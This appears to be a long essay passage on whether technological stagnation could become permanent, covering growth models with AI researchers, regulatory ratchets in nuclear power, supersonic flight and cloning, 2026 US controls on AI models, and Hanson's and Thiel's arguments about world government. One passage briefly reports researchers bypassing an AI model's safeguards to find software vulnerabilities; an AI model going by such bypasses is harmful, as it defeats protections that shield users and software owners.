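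Faster progress shortens the dangerous period only if it produces defences sooner than it produces worse dangers. The growth models can't show whether it does, because they treat technology as one number. MacAskill's reasoning about long halts gives accelerationists no argument against a ten-year pause, even if they accept all of it. MacAskill measures the harm of a halt by how much of the future is lost to the risk of disaster each century, while accelerationists usually measure it by forgone wealth and invention.

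### What AI researchers change

Jones names AI as one way his model could fail. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that if artificial researchers become as capable as human ones, a society can do more research by adding computing power. The number of researchers would then no longer depend on births.

Even a modest amount of research by AI would remove the ceiling. Suppose AI permanently adds as much research as a tenth of today's population produces. In Jones's simplest model, the human contribution still fades, but AI alone keeps technology growing by 0.2% a year. If ideas also get harder to find, growth keeps slowing, as it does with a constant population, but technology can still rise past any level.

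A rapidly growing AI workforce would have a far larger effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses almost the same equation as Jones, with β set at 2.4, and assumes that research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI matches the human total. Under that assumption, research effort increases by a factor of almost ten million, which more than offsets returns that diminish as severely as Bloom and colleagues would expect. Technology ends the decade about 50 times more advanced, which would otherwise take more than 300 years.

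In that calculation, AI can replace people in every part of research. Jones has more recently stressed the parts it might not replace. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his "weak links" argument that the slowest or most fragile part of a process limits the whole, as the rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* did. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making it free would raise output only modestly, however much of it people used. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, with AI raises output by only 19%.

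The historical record supports his view so far. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. But people still did most of the thinking with each of those technologies, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of a technology that does the thinking itself.

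Economic theorists disagree about whether weak links would hold back growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the slow improvement of human labour restrains growth. A model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough. The disagreement is mostly about speed, and even a 20-year bottleneck would not halt growth permanently.

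Whether stagnation would be permanent depends on whether any essential part of research always needs a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking the work could be that part, and argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% would hold back growth. Suppose people must always do 1% of the work behind each discovery. AI can then speed up research by at most a factor of 100, and the total still depends on how many people there are. If population falls by 1% a year and ideas get harder to find at the rates Jones uses, then even with a hundredfold increase in research, technology can reach only about 8 to 13 times its present level, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 times without AI.

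Evidence on how AI is changing research is still hard to interpret. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that AI-assisted work is taking a growing share of citations and that experiments show clear gains in writing and coding, mostly among less skilled workers. But it also finds at least five measures of research productivity, which don't rise and fall together. Papers and citations could increase while the number of important discoveries per dollar falls. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether AI research is already slowing as its problems get harder, or whether automation will first make it dramatically more productive.

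In the post *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Raising growth from 2% to 2.5% would fall far short of an intelligence explosion, but it would be even further from stagnation, since after a century the economy would be 12 times larger instead of 7 times.

AGI could, by definition, do the last 1% too, so a shrinking population could end progress only if AGI never arrived or if people never let it do that work. For instance, a law requiring human approval of every result would preserve the bottleneck long after AI had become better than the human approvers at checking results.

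## How regulation could freeze a technology

Any legislature that made people approve AI's results could later drop the requirement. Accelerationists fear that none would, because governments add rules more easily than they remove them. Critics call this the regulatory ratchet, and it works in five steps:

1. An accident or a scare creates public demand for a rule.
2. Officials get the blame if the technology hurts someone, but not for benefits that never arrive, so they keep adding precautions.
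3. The precautions raise costs, and fewer projects go ahead.
4. With fewer projects, engineers stop learning how to build cheaply, suppliers close and students choose other fields.
5. The industry becomes too small to campaign for repeal, and the people who would have gained from it don't know what they are missing.

The second step depends on which deaths people can see. Works in Progress' *Taming the stars* (2023) points out that a nuclear accident happens all at once and makes the news, while deaths from coal smoke are scattered and hard to trace. A hypothetical reactor might cause one death on average over its lifetime and prevent 50 from smoke. An official may have to answer for the one death after approving it, but will never hear from the 50 families after refusing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes the resulting incentive, which is to avoid doing anything wrong by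 not doing anything new.

The fifth step resembles what the engineer J. Storrs Hall calls the Machiavelli Effect. According to The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, people who would lose from an innovation fight it hard, while those who might gain support it weakly because the gains are uncertain. Hall used the idea to explain how established scientists captured the research money meant for nanotechnology. The same imbalance should make repeal difficult, since the people who gain from it would be customers of products that don't exist yet.

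None of this makes a freeze permanent. If a freeze had a constant 2% chance of ending each year, half of all freezes would end within 35 years, and the chance of one lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 600 million. For stagnation to be locked in, the yearly chance of repeal would have to keep falling towards zero. The last of the five steps is the most likely to cause that, so much depends on whether a dying industry can find new supporters elsewhere.

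### How long Andreessen and Hall expect it to last

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen blames a bad idea more than an accident. That idea is the Precautionary Principle, roughly the view that people should hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. He writes that activists invented it to stop civilian nuclear power, and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

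Andreessen describes a "demoralization campaign" against technology that has lasted "six decades", and says bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission". But he doesn't think the damage is permanent. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen writes that we can build them "now, anytime we decide we want to". His writing a manifesto also suggests he thinks people might choose to end the freeze.

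404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* objects that Andreessen attacks a strawman, because most critics of technology companies want a say in how people use technology, not an end to it. This is a fair complaint about his list of enemies, but a weaker answer to the regulatory ratchet, which could operate even if nobody wanted to stop a technology.

Hall's argument in *Where Is My Flying Car?* starts with the energy available to each American, which grew by about 2% a year from George Washington's time until the 1970s, then stopped growing. He blames regulation, centralised research funding and a culture that came to fear energy itself, a fear he calls "ergophobia". He argues that the great stagnation "was really the Great Strangulation", a line quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Most Important Technology Policy Book of the Past Quarter Century*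 (2022).

Hall says this fear has lasted half a century and asks whether it is a sign of "fatal decline" or only the splash as progress hits "the puddle of prosperity". He doesn't answer directly, but he isn't resigned to decline. Astral Codex Ten quotes him predicting that robotic flying cars as fast as today's airliners could be common by 2062.

Some estimates of the damage are too high. Hall calculates that without the cost of lawsuits, about 2% of GDP, the American economy would be twice its present size. The Roots of Progress cites a correction from the economics writer Noah Smith, that such savings wouldn't necessarily compound. Removing a 2% cost makes an economy about 2% larger once, whereas doubling it in 35 years would take an extra 2% of growth every year. Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* estimates that Americans would each use about 30 times as much energy if the old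 trend had continued. That matches 50 years of growth at 7%, but 7% is the historical rate for total energy use, not use per person. At Hall's per-person rate of 2%, each American would use about 2.7 times as much.

Flying cars also face problems that regulation did not cause. Seliger (2020), in a review also titled *Where Is My Flying Car?*, replies that flying is difficult, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. Hall admits that the whole air traffic system would need to be redesigned, because the United States has about 200,000 aircraft and nearly 300 million cars.

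### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' strongest example. According to Works in Progress, it cost about three cents per kilowatt-hour in the 1960s, in 2023 dollars and including construction, which is less than half of current American electricity prices. Hall's book reports that the cost of plants was falling by about 25% with each doubling of capacity. Three more doublings at that rate would have cut plant costs by another 58%.

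The rules tightened in stages. In 1971 a federal court told the Atomic Energy Commission to prepare environmental impact statements, and the commission stopped licensing plants for 18 months while it worked out how. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People living nearby received about as much radiation as on a flight from New York to Los Angeles, but the public was angry at having been lied to and strongly supported stricter rules.

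Works in Progress mainly blames the principle that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable". It argues that regulators treat any precaution as reasonable as long as nuclear electricity costs no more than the alternatives. If nuclear power costs six cents per kilowatt-hour and a fuel shortage raises the price of other electricity to ten, precautions costing another four cents look affordable. When the shortage ends and other electricity falls to seven cents, the precautions remain, nuclear power still costs ten, and nobody builds a plant. But the official definition includes weighing costs against benefits, so the complaint is about how regulators apply it. The article also openly advocates nuclear power.

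The freeze was long but incomplete. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says that the United States built no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, but notes that this isn't quite fair, because the period runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, a reactor at Vogtle in Georgia begun in 2013. The gap between the two starts was 35 years, and builders finished older projects during that time. Nuclear power has supplied about 20% of American electricity since the late 1980s, while in 1973 the government had expected it to supply 55.8% by 2000.

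Economic conditions also contributed to nuclear power's decline in the United States. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Rules were already tightening by then, but the 1973 oil crisis and the recession after it had also slowed growth in electricity demand, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took a decade to build. Later, cheap natural gas undercut even plants that owners had already paid for, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

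Vogtle's two new reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and were finished about seven years late. The builders were using a new design, and their workers had little experience of nuclear construction. That inexperience was partly a result of the freeze, as the fourth step of the ratchet predicts, so nobody can say exactly how much of the extra cost came from regulation and how much from bad management.

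The US has begun to loosen its regulation of nuclear reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license reactors faster. The NRC followed with a 553-page proposal in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it finalised a narrower rule that lets companies support their applications with results from reactors tested by the Energy or War departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor rules completed under the order. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its expert safety committee to new or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

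These two changes make reviews quicker, but applicants must still show that their reactors meet the NRC's requirements. The changes have not yet led to a cheap reactor. But nuclear power found new supporters outside its own shrunken industry. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart, to match the demand of its data centres.

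### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because people on the ground objected to sonic booms. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so even a quiet airliner could not fly supersonically over land. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to develop quiet supersonic aircraft, and the lack of them then seemed to justify the ban.

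But supersonic travel was in trouble before the ban took effect. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the British-French Concorde in January 1973, though they could probably see the ban coming. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, where it could legally fly at full speed. Even so, only 14 entered airline service, and they burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets.

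The ban on supersonic flight over land can't fully explain why supersonic passenger service ended, because nobody replaced Concorde on the ocean routes either. But the ban did close routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and serving them might have let a manufacturer spread its development costs over many more aircraft. Regulation made a doubtful business worse, and it is hard to say whether the business would have succeeded without it.

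The reversal began in June 2025, when Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban and write a noise standard to replace it. Five months earlier, a test aircraft from the start-up Boom Supersonic had broken the sound barrier over California, and the company reported that no audible boom had reached the ground. The old industry had gone, but Boom had a reason to lobby for repeal and a test flight to support its case. Repeal took 52 years, and Boom still has to build an airliner that makes money.

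### Human cloning

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Dozens of countries later banned the practice, though the US Congress never passed a nationwide ban. Almost 30 years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person, and there is no sign that this is about to change.

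For human cloning, the lack of demand may matter more than the law. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method, two healthy infants from 79 embryos implanted in 21 surrogate mothers. Few doctors would try that on women even where it was legal, and infertile couples have better options. Medical researchers wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, but from 2006 they learned to make similar cells from ordinary adult tissue.

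Bans on human cloning froze one use of a technology that went on improving, and companies now sell clones of pets, horses and cattle. AI Impacts lists cloning soldiers among the temptations that governments have resisted, and notes that China arrested a researcher who had edited human genes. These cases show that a ban can last for decades when it is popular and few people want what it prohibits, but they are a poor guide to AI, which many people and companies want.

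### The first controls on AI models

The United States first forced a company to withdraw leading AI models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

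The cause of the export controls was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) instead blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

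At the government's request, but without a formal order, OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, only as a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 vetted partners had access until the Commerce Department cleared a wider release in July.

In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump had expressly denied creating any mandatory licensing. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government shut off a competitor's models can hardly treat the next request as voluntary. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework"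 in August and declined to publish it.

Secrecy could make a ratchet worse. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to win approval. Without a fixed standard, officials can always ask for one more precaution, as critics say they do with nuclear power. Licensing can also create its own supporters. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* quotes Kristian Stout warning that the process could favour established companies, which would then have a reason to defend it.

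These few months show that a government can use powers it already has to take a leading model away from the public within days, and that it can give the model back. They can't show how often such controls would last, because even if half of them became permanent, two in a row would both end quickly a quarter of the time. The restrictions also applied to who could use finished models, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a ban on developing new ones.

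Even a restriction that is quickly reversed can leave new obligations behind. The 18-month halt in nuclear licensing ended in the 1970s, but the duty to prepare environmental statements remained. Anthropic got its models back after adding a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to some future models. These may be sensible precautions, and they may loosen with time, but this early they are hard to distinguish from the start of regulation that only tightens.

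### When governments do repeal rules

The opposing view is that governments often back down once people can see how a rule hurts them, or once rivals get ahead. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay by Michael Aaron Cody for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June controls failed because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered similar abilities throughout. Cody gives earlier examples from software. American officials treated strong encryption as a munition in the early 1990s, but by 1996 they had moved most commercial encryption to lighter controls because they couldn't contain published mathematics. After a 2013 international agreement to control hacking software, the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule when security researchers protested that it would restrict legitimate testing.

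Cody's explanation of the June reversal is plausible, but the reversal may also have happened because the government got the safeguards it had asked for. Competition did affect the order behind the controls. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says that Trump withdrew a draft in May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, and the version he signed cut this to 30, according to Lawfare. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI early in his second term, but his own administration then went much further than Biden's had, so repealing rules does not guarantee that stricter ones won't follow.

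Repeal seems easiest when people can compare life with and without a rule. Before Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, airlines that flew only within California or Texas were exempt from federal price controls and charged much less than those flying similar distances between states, and passengers and politicians could see the difference. If regulation has kept everyone from selling a technology, people may have no such comparison.

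Even a successful rival may not be enough to end a freeze. While American construction was frozen, France built most of its nuclear plants, which came to supply about 70% of its electricity, yet the United States didn't follow. Americans had plenty of coal and gas, so they noticed little harm from falling behind in reactors. A country that fell behind in AI would probably notice sooner, especially if its armed forces depended on AI.

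AI Impacts suggests a milder possibility, in which a regulatory ratchet stops AI while everything else continues. It finds that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that American growth and innovation continued in other industries while nuclear power stagnated. Stopping AI could matter more than stopping reactors if a shrinking population leaves too few human researchers. But in Jones's model that problem develops slowly, so after a 50-year freeze a society would probably still have the people and money to resume AI development.

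## Why a permanent halt would need worldwide control

A regulatory ratchet can stop a technology in one country, but other countries can keep developing it. Suppose a country restricts research so heavily that its economy stops growing, while a rival with a tenth of its output keeps growing by 2% a year. The rival catches up after 116 years, or after 47 years if it grows by 5%. The first country might still keep its restrictions, as the United States did while France was building reactors, but that wouldn't stop the rival. A stagnation lock-in is a halt for the whole world, so a ban would have to permanently bind every country able to continue the work.

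The theory behind effective accelerationism has the same gap. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon argues that central control is counterproductive over long periods, when "an adaptive system would start outperforming a static one". If he is right, a static society can last only when no adaptive society competes with it. Robin Hanson and Peter Thiel have each described how that competition might stop.

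### Fisher's theorem and competing societies

Part of Verdon's case against central control is that no government can see everything that happens in a society, reports lose accuracy on their way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Even a government that watched everybody would have to plan with models simple enough for people to understand, and he thinks no such model can capture a whole society. These are good reasons to expect a world government to plan badly, but they don't show that it would fall, because a bad planner with no rivals can stay in power for a long time. An AI planner also might not need models that people can understand.

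The rest of his case is about variety, and it relies on Fisher's theorem. A simple version is easy to prove. Suppose a population consists of groups that each grow at a fixed rate *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, and let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be each group's share of the total. The average growth rate *m* is the sum of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub>. A group's share changes at the rate *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*), so groups that grow faster than average gain ground. The average growth rate therefore rises at the rate

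Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*)*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*)²,

which is the variance of the growth rates.

If half the world's economy grows by 1% a year and half by 3%, the variance in growth rates is 0.01², or 0.0001, and average growth rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two halves grew by 0% and 4%, the average would rise four times as fast, and if both grew by 2%, it wouldn't rise at all. Selection also reduces this variation. After a century, the 3% group makes up 88% of the economy and the variance has fallen by more than half, so further improvement needs a supply of new variants.

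This proof doesn't depend on genes, so it also works for firms or countries as long as each keeps its own growth rate. Societies meet that condition much less well than organisms do, because a government can reverse its policy or copy a neighbour's. There are also only about 200 countries, and few ever die out. Copying can spread a good idea faster than selection does, but it can also spread a bad one, and it reduces variety either way. Even in biology, the theorem covers only the effect of selection on heritable differences, and a worsening environment can lower average fitness at the same time.

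"Fitness" here also means growth in numbers, not wealth or inventiveness. A religious community that had many children and shunned new technology would count as very fit. The theorem also assumes that a failing group harms only itself. If one country's experiment could kill people everywhere, as longtermists fear with AI, more variety would also mean more chances of a disaster that no group survived.

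Under a worldwide ban, the variance between countries is zero. If every country obeys the same rule, none can gain on the others by ignoring it, and selection between countries can't remove it. So the theorem gives a reason to expect a static country to lose to adaptive rivals, but no reason to expect worldwide stagnation to end. Verdon hopes for many "network states" with different systems of government, competing for members and capital. They would preserve variety only while people were free to move between them.

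### How every country could adopt the same rule

Hanson asked in *The World Forager Elite* why, if nations compete, one nation's decision to give up a technology would not make the others keener to try it. He wrote it during the Covid-19 pandemic, just after discussing Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?*.

Hanson answers that policy-makers everywhere take part in the same conversation, so they can coordinate without a central authority or a treaty. Influential people around the world talk to one another and form a consensus. Regulators then follow it, because they would get far more blame for a failure if they had departed from what other countries were doing. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree on what to do, after which anyone who doesn't go along loses status.

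A worldwide ban is far more durable if countries follow a shared consensus than if they decide separately. Suppose 20 countries could develop a forbidden technology, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its ban for a century. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep the ban is 12%. If they all follow a single consensus that has a 90% chance of lasting the century, the chance is 90%. Over ten centuries, the chance falls to less than one in a billion with independent decisions and to 35% with a single consensus.

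Hanson's examples include radio spectrum, where most countries copied an American system of government control that he considers worse than the property rights it replaced. He also cites aviation, human cloning and limits on betting markets. His most dramatic case is the start of the pandemic, when public health authorities took only weeks to abandon their usual approach to new viruses and most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks. He adds John Nye's suggestion that only a few countries can pursue a technology in its early years, so they write the first rules, and regulators elsewhere are later reluctant to defy them. Advanced AI, which a handful of companies in the United States and China dominate, would fit this pattern.

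Some of these examples are weaker than others. Hanson concedes that nuclear power may be a special case, because major powers had military reasons to control its spread and few countries could build it on the necessary scale. Few people wanted human cloning in the first place. Governments did have new evidence in early 2020, when patients overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, and they didn't all react the same way. Sweden, for example, kept its restaurants and primary schools open. In 2021 British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the virus, a kind of trial that Hanson had said every country rejected. Genetically modified crops cover much of America's farmland and very little of Europe's.

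A reader of Hanson's essay offered a simpler explanation for why countries have similar aviation rules. After a crash, bereaved families and their lawyers press politicians to prevent another, and this pressure could arise in any country without the help of an international elite. Either explanation makes a worldwide ban easier to imagine than the theory of competing nations does. But countries seem least likely to adopt the same rules when their governments think a technology will decide who is strongest, as Trump's reported worry about Chinese AI companies suggests.

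### From shared rules to a ban on leaving

A consensus can also change. Hanson observes that policy now varies far more over time than between countries, because elites everywhere change their minds together as fashions shift. This supports his account of how a ban could spread, but it is also evidence that the ban would not be permanent. A ban that depended on elite opinion could end everywhere at once, perhaps as suddenly as health policy changed in 2020. To make it permanent, somebody would have to stop opinion from changing or enforce the ban whatever elites thought.

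Hanson expects a world government to exercise this control. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he argues that talk, travel and trade have long been merging the world's cultures, while states have become larger, more centralised and more capable. If these trends continue, they lead to a world government that intervenes in more areas of life and is better at repressing dissent that might end it. He expects the same trends even if human-level AIs come to dominate society. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he adds that people seldom stop trying to govern something because they have failed at it. For example, governments have responded to an unwinnable war on drugs with larger budgets and more powers.

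This extrapolation leaves out the opposite trend toward more governments. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Both trends may be real, since banking or aviation rules can still become global while the number of governments rises. But a world with common banking rules is still far from having a single authority that can enforce its will everywhere.

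Once such an authority existed, its only possible rivals would be people who had left the Earth. Hanson thinks a world government would want to stop them for the same reasons people had wanted a world government. If it had brought economic competition, population growth and changes in values under control, an independent colony around another star could abandon all of these controls locally, and its growing population and cheaper industries might eventually threaten those at home. The colony could also resume any research that the Earth had banned.

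Distant colonies would be very hard to control. If a colony is 25 light years away, Earth must wait 50 years for the answer to a question, so the colonists must make most decisions themselves. A single colony that broke free and kept expanding could undo the government's success in controlling all the others. A government that valued its regulations enough might therefore forbid settlements too far away to control.

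Hanson sees four possible long-run outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Hanson's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Free settlement | Fairly independent expeditions settle other stars, and their varied cultures start competing again | Expansion succeeds, but the settlers' powerful descendants may contest control of the Earth |
| Lasting catastrophe | A disaster is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half a billion years that the Earth can still support advanced life | Hard to bring about, since even a full-scale nuclear war wouldn't be enough |
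| Controlled settlement | Expeditions leave, but the Earth restricts them too tightly for them to become rivals or develop varied cultures | Unlikely, because control at such distances seems extremely difficult |
| No settlement | A stable world government lets no colonists leave | The largest remaining obstacle to expansion |

His ranking follows mostly by elimination. If civilisation can recover from nearly any disaster, and nobody can control distant colonies, the main way to prevent expansion is to stop it at the start.

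Hanson connects this outcome to the "great filter", his term for everything that prevents lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation visible from far away. There are roughly 10<sup>24</sup> planets and no sign of such a civilisation, so the filter must be enormous, and he guesses that a substantial part of it still lies ahead of us. However, the absence of visible civilisations is weak evidence for restrictive world governments. If such governments stopped nine out of ten civilisations from expanding, the number of visible ones would fall only tenfold. Nearly all of the absence would still need another explanation, perhaps that life or complex cells rarely arise.

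The ban is also fragile because a single escape could defeat it. Suppose one group per century tries to leave and the government stops 99.9% of attempts. The chance that nobody has escaped would be 99% after 1,000 years, 37% after 100,000 years, and about one in 22,000 after a million. One of Hanson's readers asked what sort of tyranny could prevent every escape for ever when even North Korea can't. A starship should be easier to spot than a person crossing a river, although MacAskill expects future probes could be small and very fast. The government's best hope might be that almost nobody wants to make such a long, expensive and dangerous journey.

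### Whether a world government would rot

Hanson gives some of the best reasons to doubt that a world government would last. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he divides complex systems into those that keep improving and those that decay. Biospheres and industries with many competing firms tend to improve, while individual organisms decay. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, although they seem no more likely to die.

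In Hanson's account, software and legal codes grow tangled because each hasty change makes more of their parts depend on one another. A thorough reorganisation, such as the one Emperor Justinian ordered for Roman law, can restore some flexibility. A world government would be a single system without competitors, so it looks more like an old program than a biosphere. Hanson leaves open whether a very simple, modular design might be enough to prevent the decay. In a December 2023 postscript, he cites Scheffer and colleagues' study of how states age.

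But a world government could become rigid and incompetent and still stay in power. A company abandons an old program because a better one becomes available, while a world government would have no replacement waiting. Its decay would make stagnation worse without ending it. Decay would threaten the halt only if the government became too weak to suppress rebels or stop people from leaving.

Hanson thinks that present kinds of government would reach that point fairly soon. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that they become less competent and less accountable as they grow, that many people would regard a world government as illegitimate, and that a world government of this kind probably wouldn't last long. He worries that somebody will invent a better kind. He has long promoted "futarchy", in which a society chooses its goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve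 them. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, while the population comfortably shrank towards extinction. An AGI that enforced a constitution could play the same role. In either case, permanence depends on a form of government that nobody has tried on a large scale.

Hanson expects that whenever a world government fell, the next civilisation would centralise too. But a series of such governments would be unlikely to stop expansion permanently. If a new one arose every 10,000 years, there would be 50,000 of them in the half a billion years he allows. If settlers had only a one in 1,000 chance of escaping in each interval between governments, about 50 groups would escape, and the chance that none did would be negligible. To block expansion for good, one government would have to stay in control for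 nearly all of that time.

Hanson's strongest reply to the problem of rot is that a government may not need to adapt for ever. He argues that once technological innovation has run out, a government only has to maintain its abilities and its control of the Earth, which doesn't require it to be especially flexible or inventive. This fits his explanation of why software decays, since a program that never needed new features or had to run on new machines would be much less likely to become tangled. An end to innovation wouldn't prevent quarrels among officials, though, and these have brought down many states where new technology played no part.

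If almost nothing is left to invent, as the reply supposes, the civilisation has reached technological maturity, so its lack of progress isn't a stagnation lock-in. Bostrom's classification would instead treat it as a flawed realisation, because the civilisation would have given up settling other stars and lost much of its variety. A government that stopped technology near today's level would have a harder task, because it would have to keep everyone from making the many useful inventions still within reach, including weapons and ways of avoiding surveillance. Hanson's argument for durability is therefore weakest for the early halt that accelerationists fear most.

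### Thiel's fear of a one-world state

In Hanson's account, world government arrives gradually. Thiel thinks fear could bring it about this century. In a February 2024 interview with Tyler Cowen (*Political Theology*, Conversations with Tyler), he said that any list of existential risks such as nuclear war, bioweapons and AI should also include "a one-world totalitarian government", which he found at least as scary as the others.

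In his Hoover Institution interview that October, he explained how one might arise. Two novels from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, describe an Antichrist who comes to rule the world, but neither convincingly explains how. In Thiel's retelling, the Antichrist just gives hypnotic speeches and people submit. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation, because people will accept controls they would otherwise refuse if they believe the alternative is the end of the world. The interviewer played part of a 1946 film about atomic energy whose message was "one world or none".

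Without the religious language, the argument has five steps:

1. Some technologies become dangerous enough to threaten everyone.
2. Frightened people demand protection, and no single country can provide it.
3. Governments create a worldwide authority, which must watch everybody closely to be effective.
4. With no country outside its reach, nobody can check its power or escape it.
5. It blocks new technology, growth ends, and politics becomes a fight over a fixed amount of wealth.

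Thiel illustrates the fourth step with taxes. Americans who dislike California's taxes can move to Texas or Florida, which limits how far California can raise them. A world state would have no such limit because people would have nowhere else to go, and Thiel compares it to "East Germany with no escape". This applies Verdon's point about competition to people, and it is the most convincing part of the argument because it doesn't require the rulers to be wicked.

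The second and third steps have much less support from history. Fear of nuclear war was intense after 1945, and in 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads instead. Fear later helped produce arms treaties and international inspections, but nine countries have nuclear weapons today and no world government controls them. As Thiel could reply, AI surveillance makes enforcement easier than it was in 1946, but countries would still have to trust whoever ran the surveillance.

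Thiel sees signs that a world state is already emerging. In one of four talks he gave in San Francisco in 2025, covered in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he named tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system" and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. Much of this system depends on the power of one country, the United States, and on the banks that need its currency. Governments can cooperate closely in following money, but much remains outside their control. Russia, for example, kept selling oil to China and India after Western governments imposed sanctions in 2022.

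Thiel also argues that we should worry more about a world state than about other catastrophes because "no one's worried about it". How much attention a danger receives affects how useful further attention would be, but it is weak evidence of how likely the danger is. His premise is also wrong, because Bostrom, whom Thiel treats as the leading advocate of global policing, had listed repressive world government as an existential risk 22 years earlier. MacAskill and other longtermists have since written about it at length.

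In Thiel's telling of the biblical story, the one-world state fails and Armageddon follows. He therefore explains how worldwide control might begin, but not how it could last. To show that a halt could be permanent, an accelerationist still has to point to something like Hanson's stable government, or a regime that AGI protects.

### Thiel's theology and his business interests

In his San Francisco lectures, Thiel warned of a false rescuer, describing the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires" who argue for world government to achieve this. But the worldwide halt to advanced AI that Yudkowsky has called for is much narrower than stopping all science, even if enforcing it would take some of the same powers.

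*The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026), by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, is almost entirely about religion. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and saw signs of the Antichrist in the work of Hans Küng, a theologian who sought world peace through an ethic common to all religions. The argument about AI safety researchers and regulators comes from the lectures. Lichtenberg attributes it to this essay, which mentions neither group.

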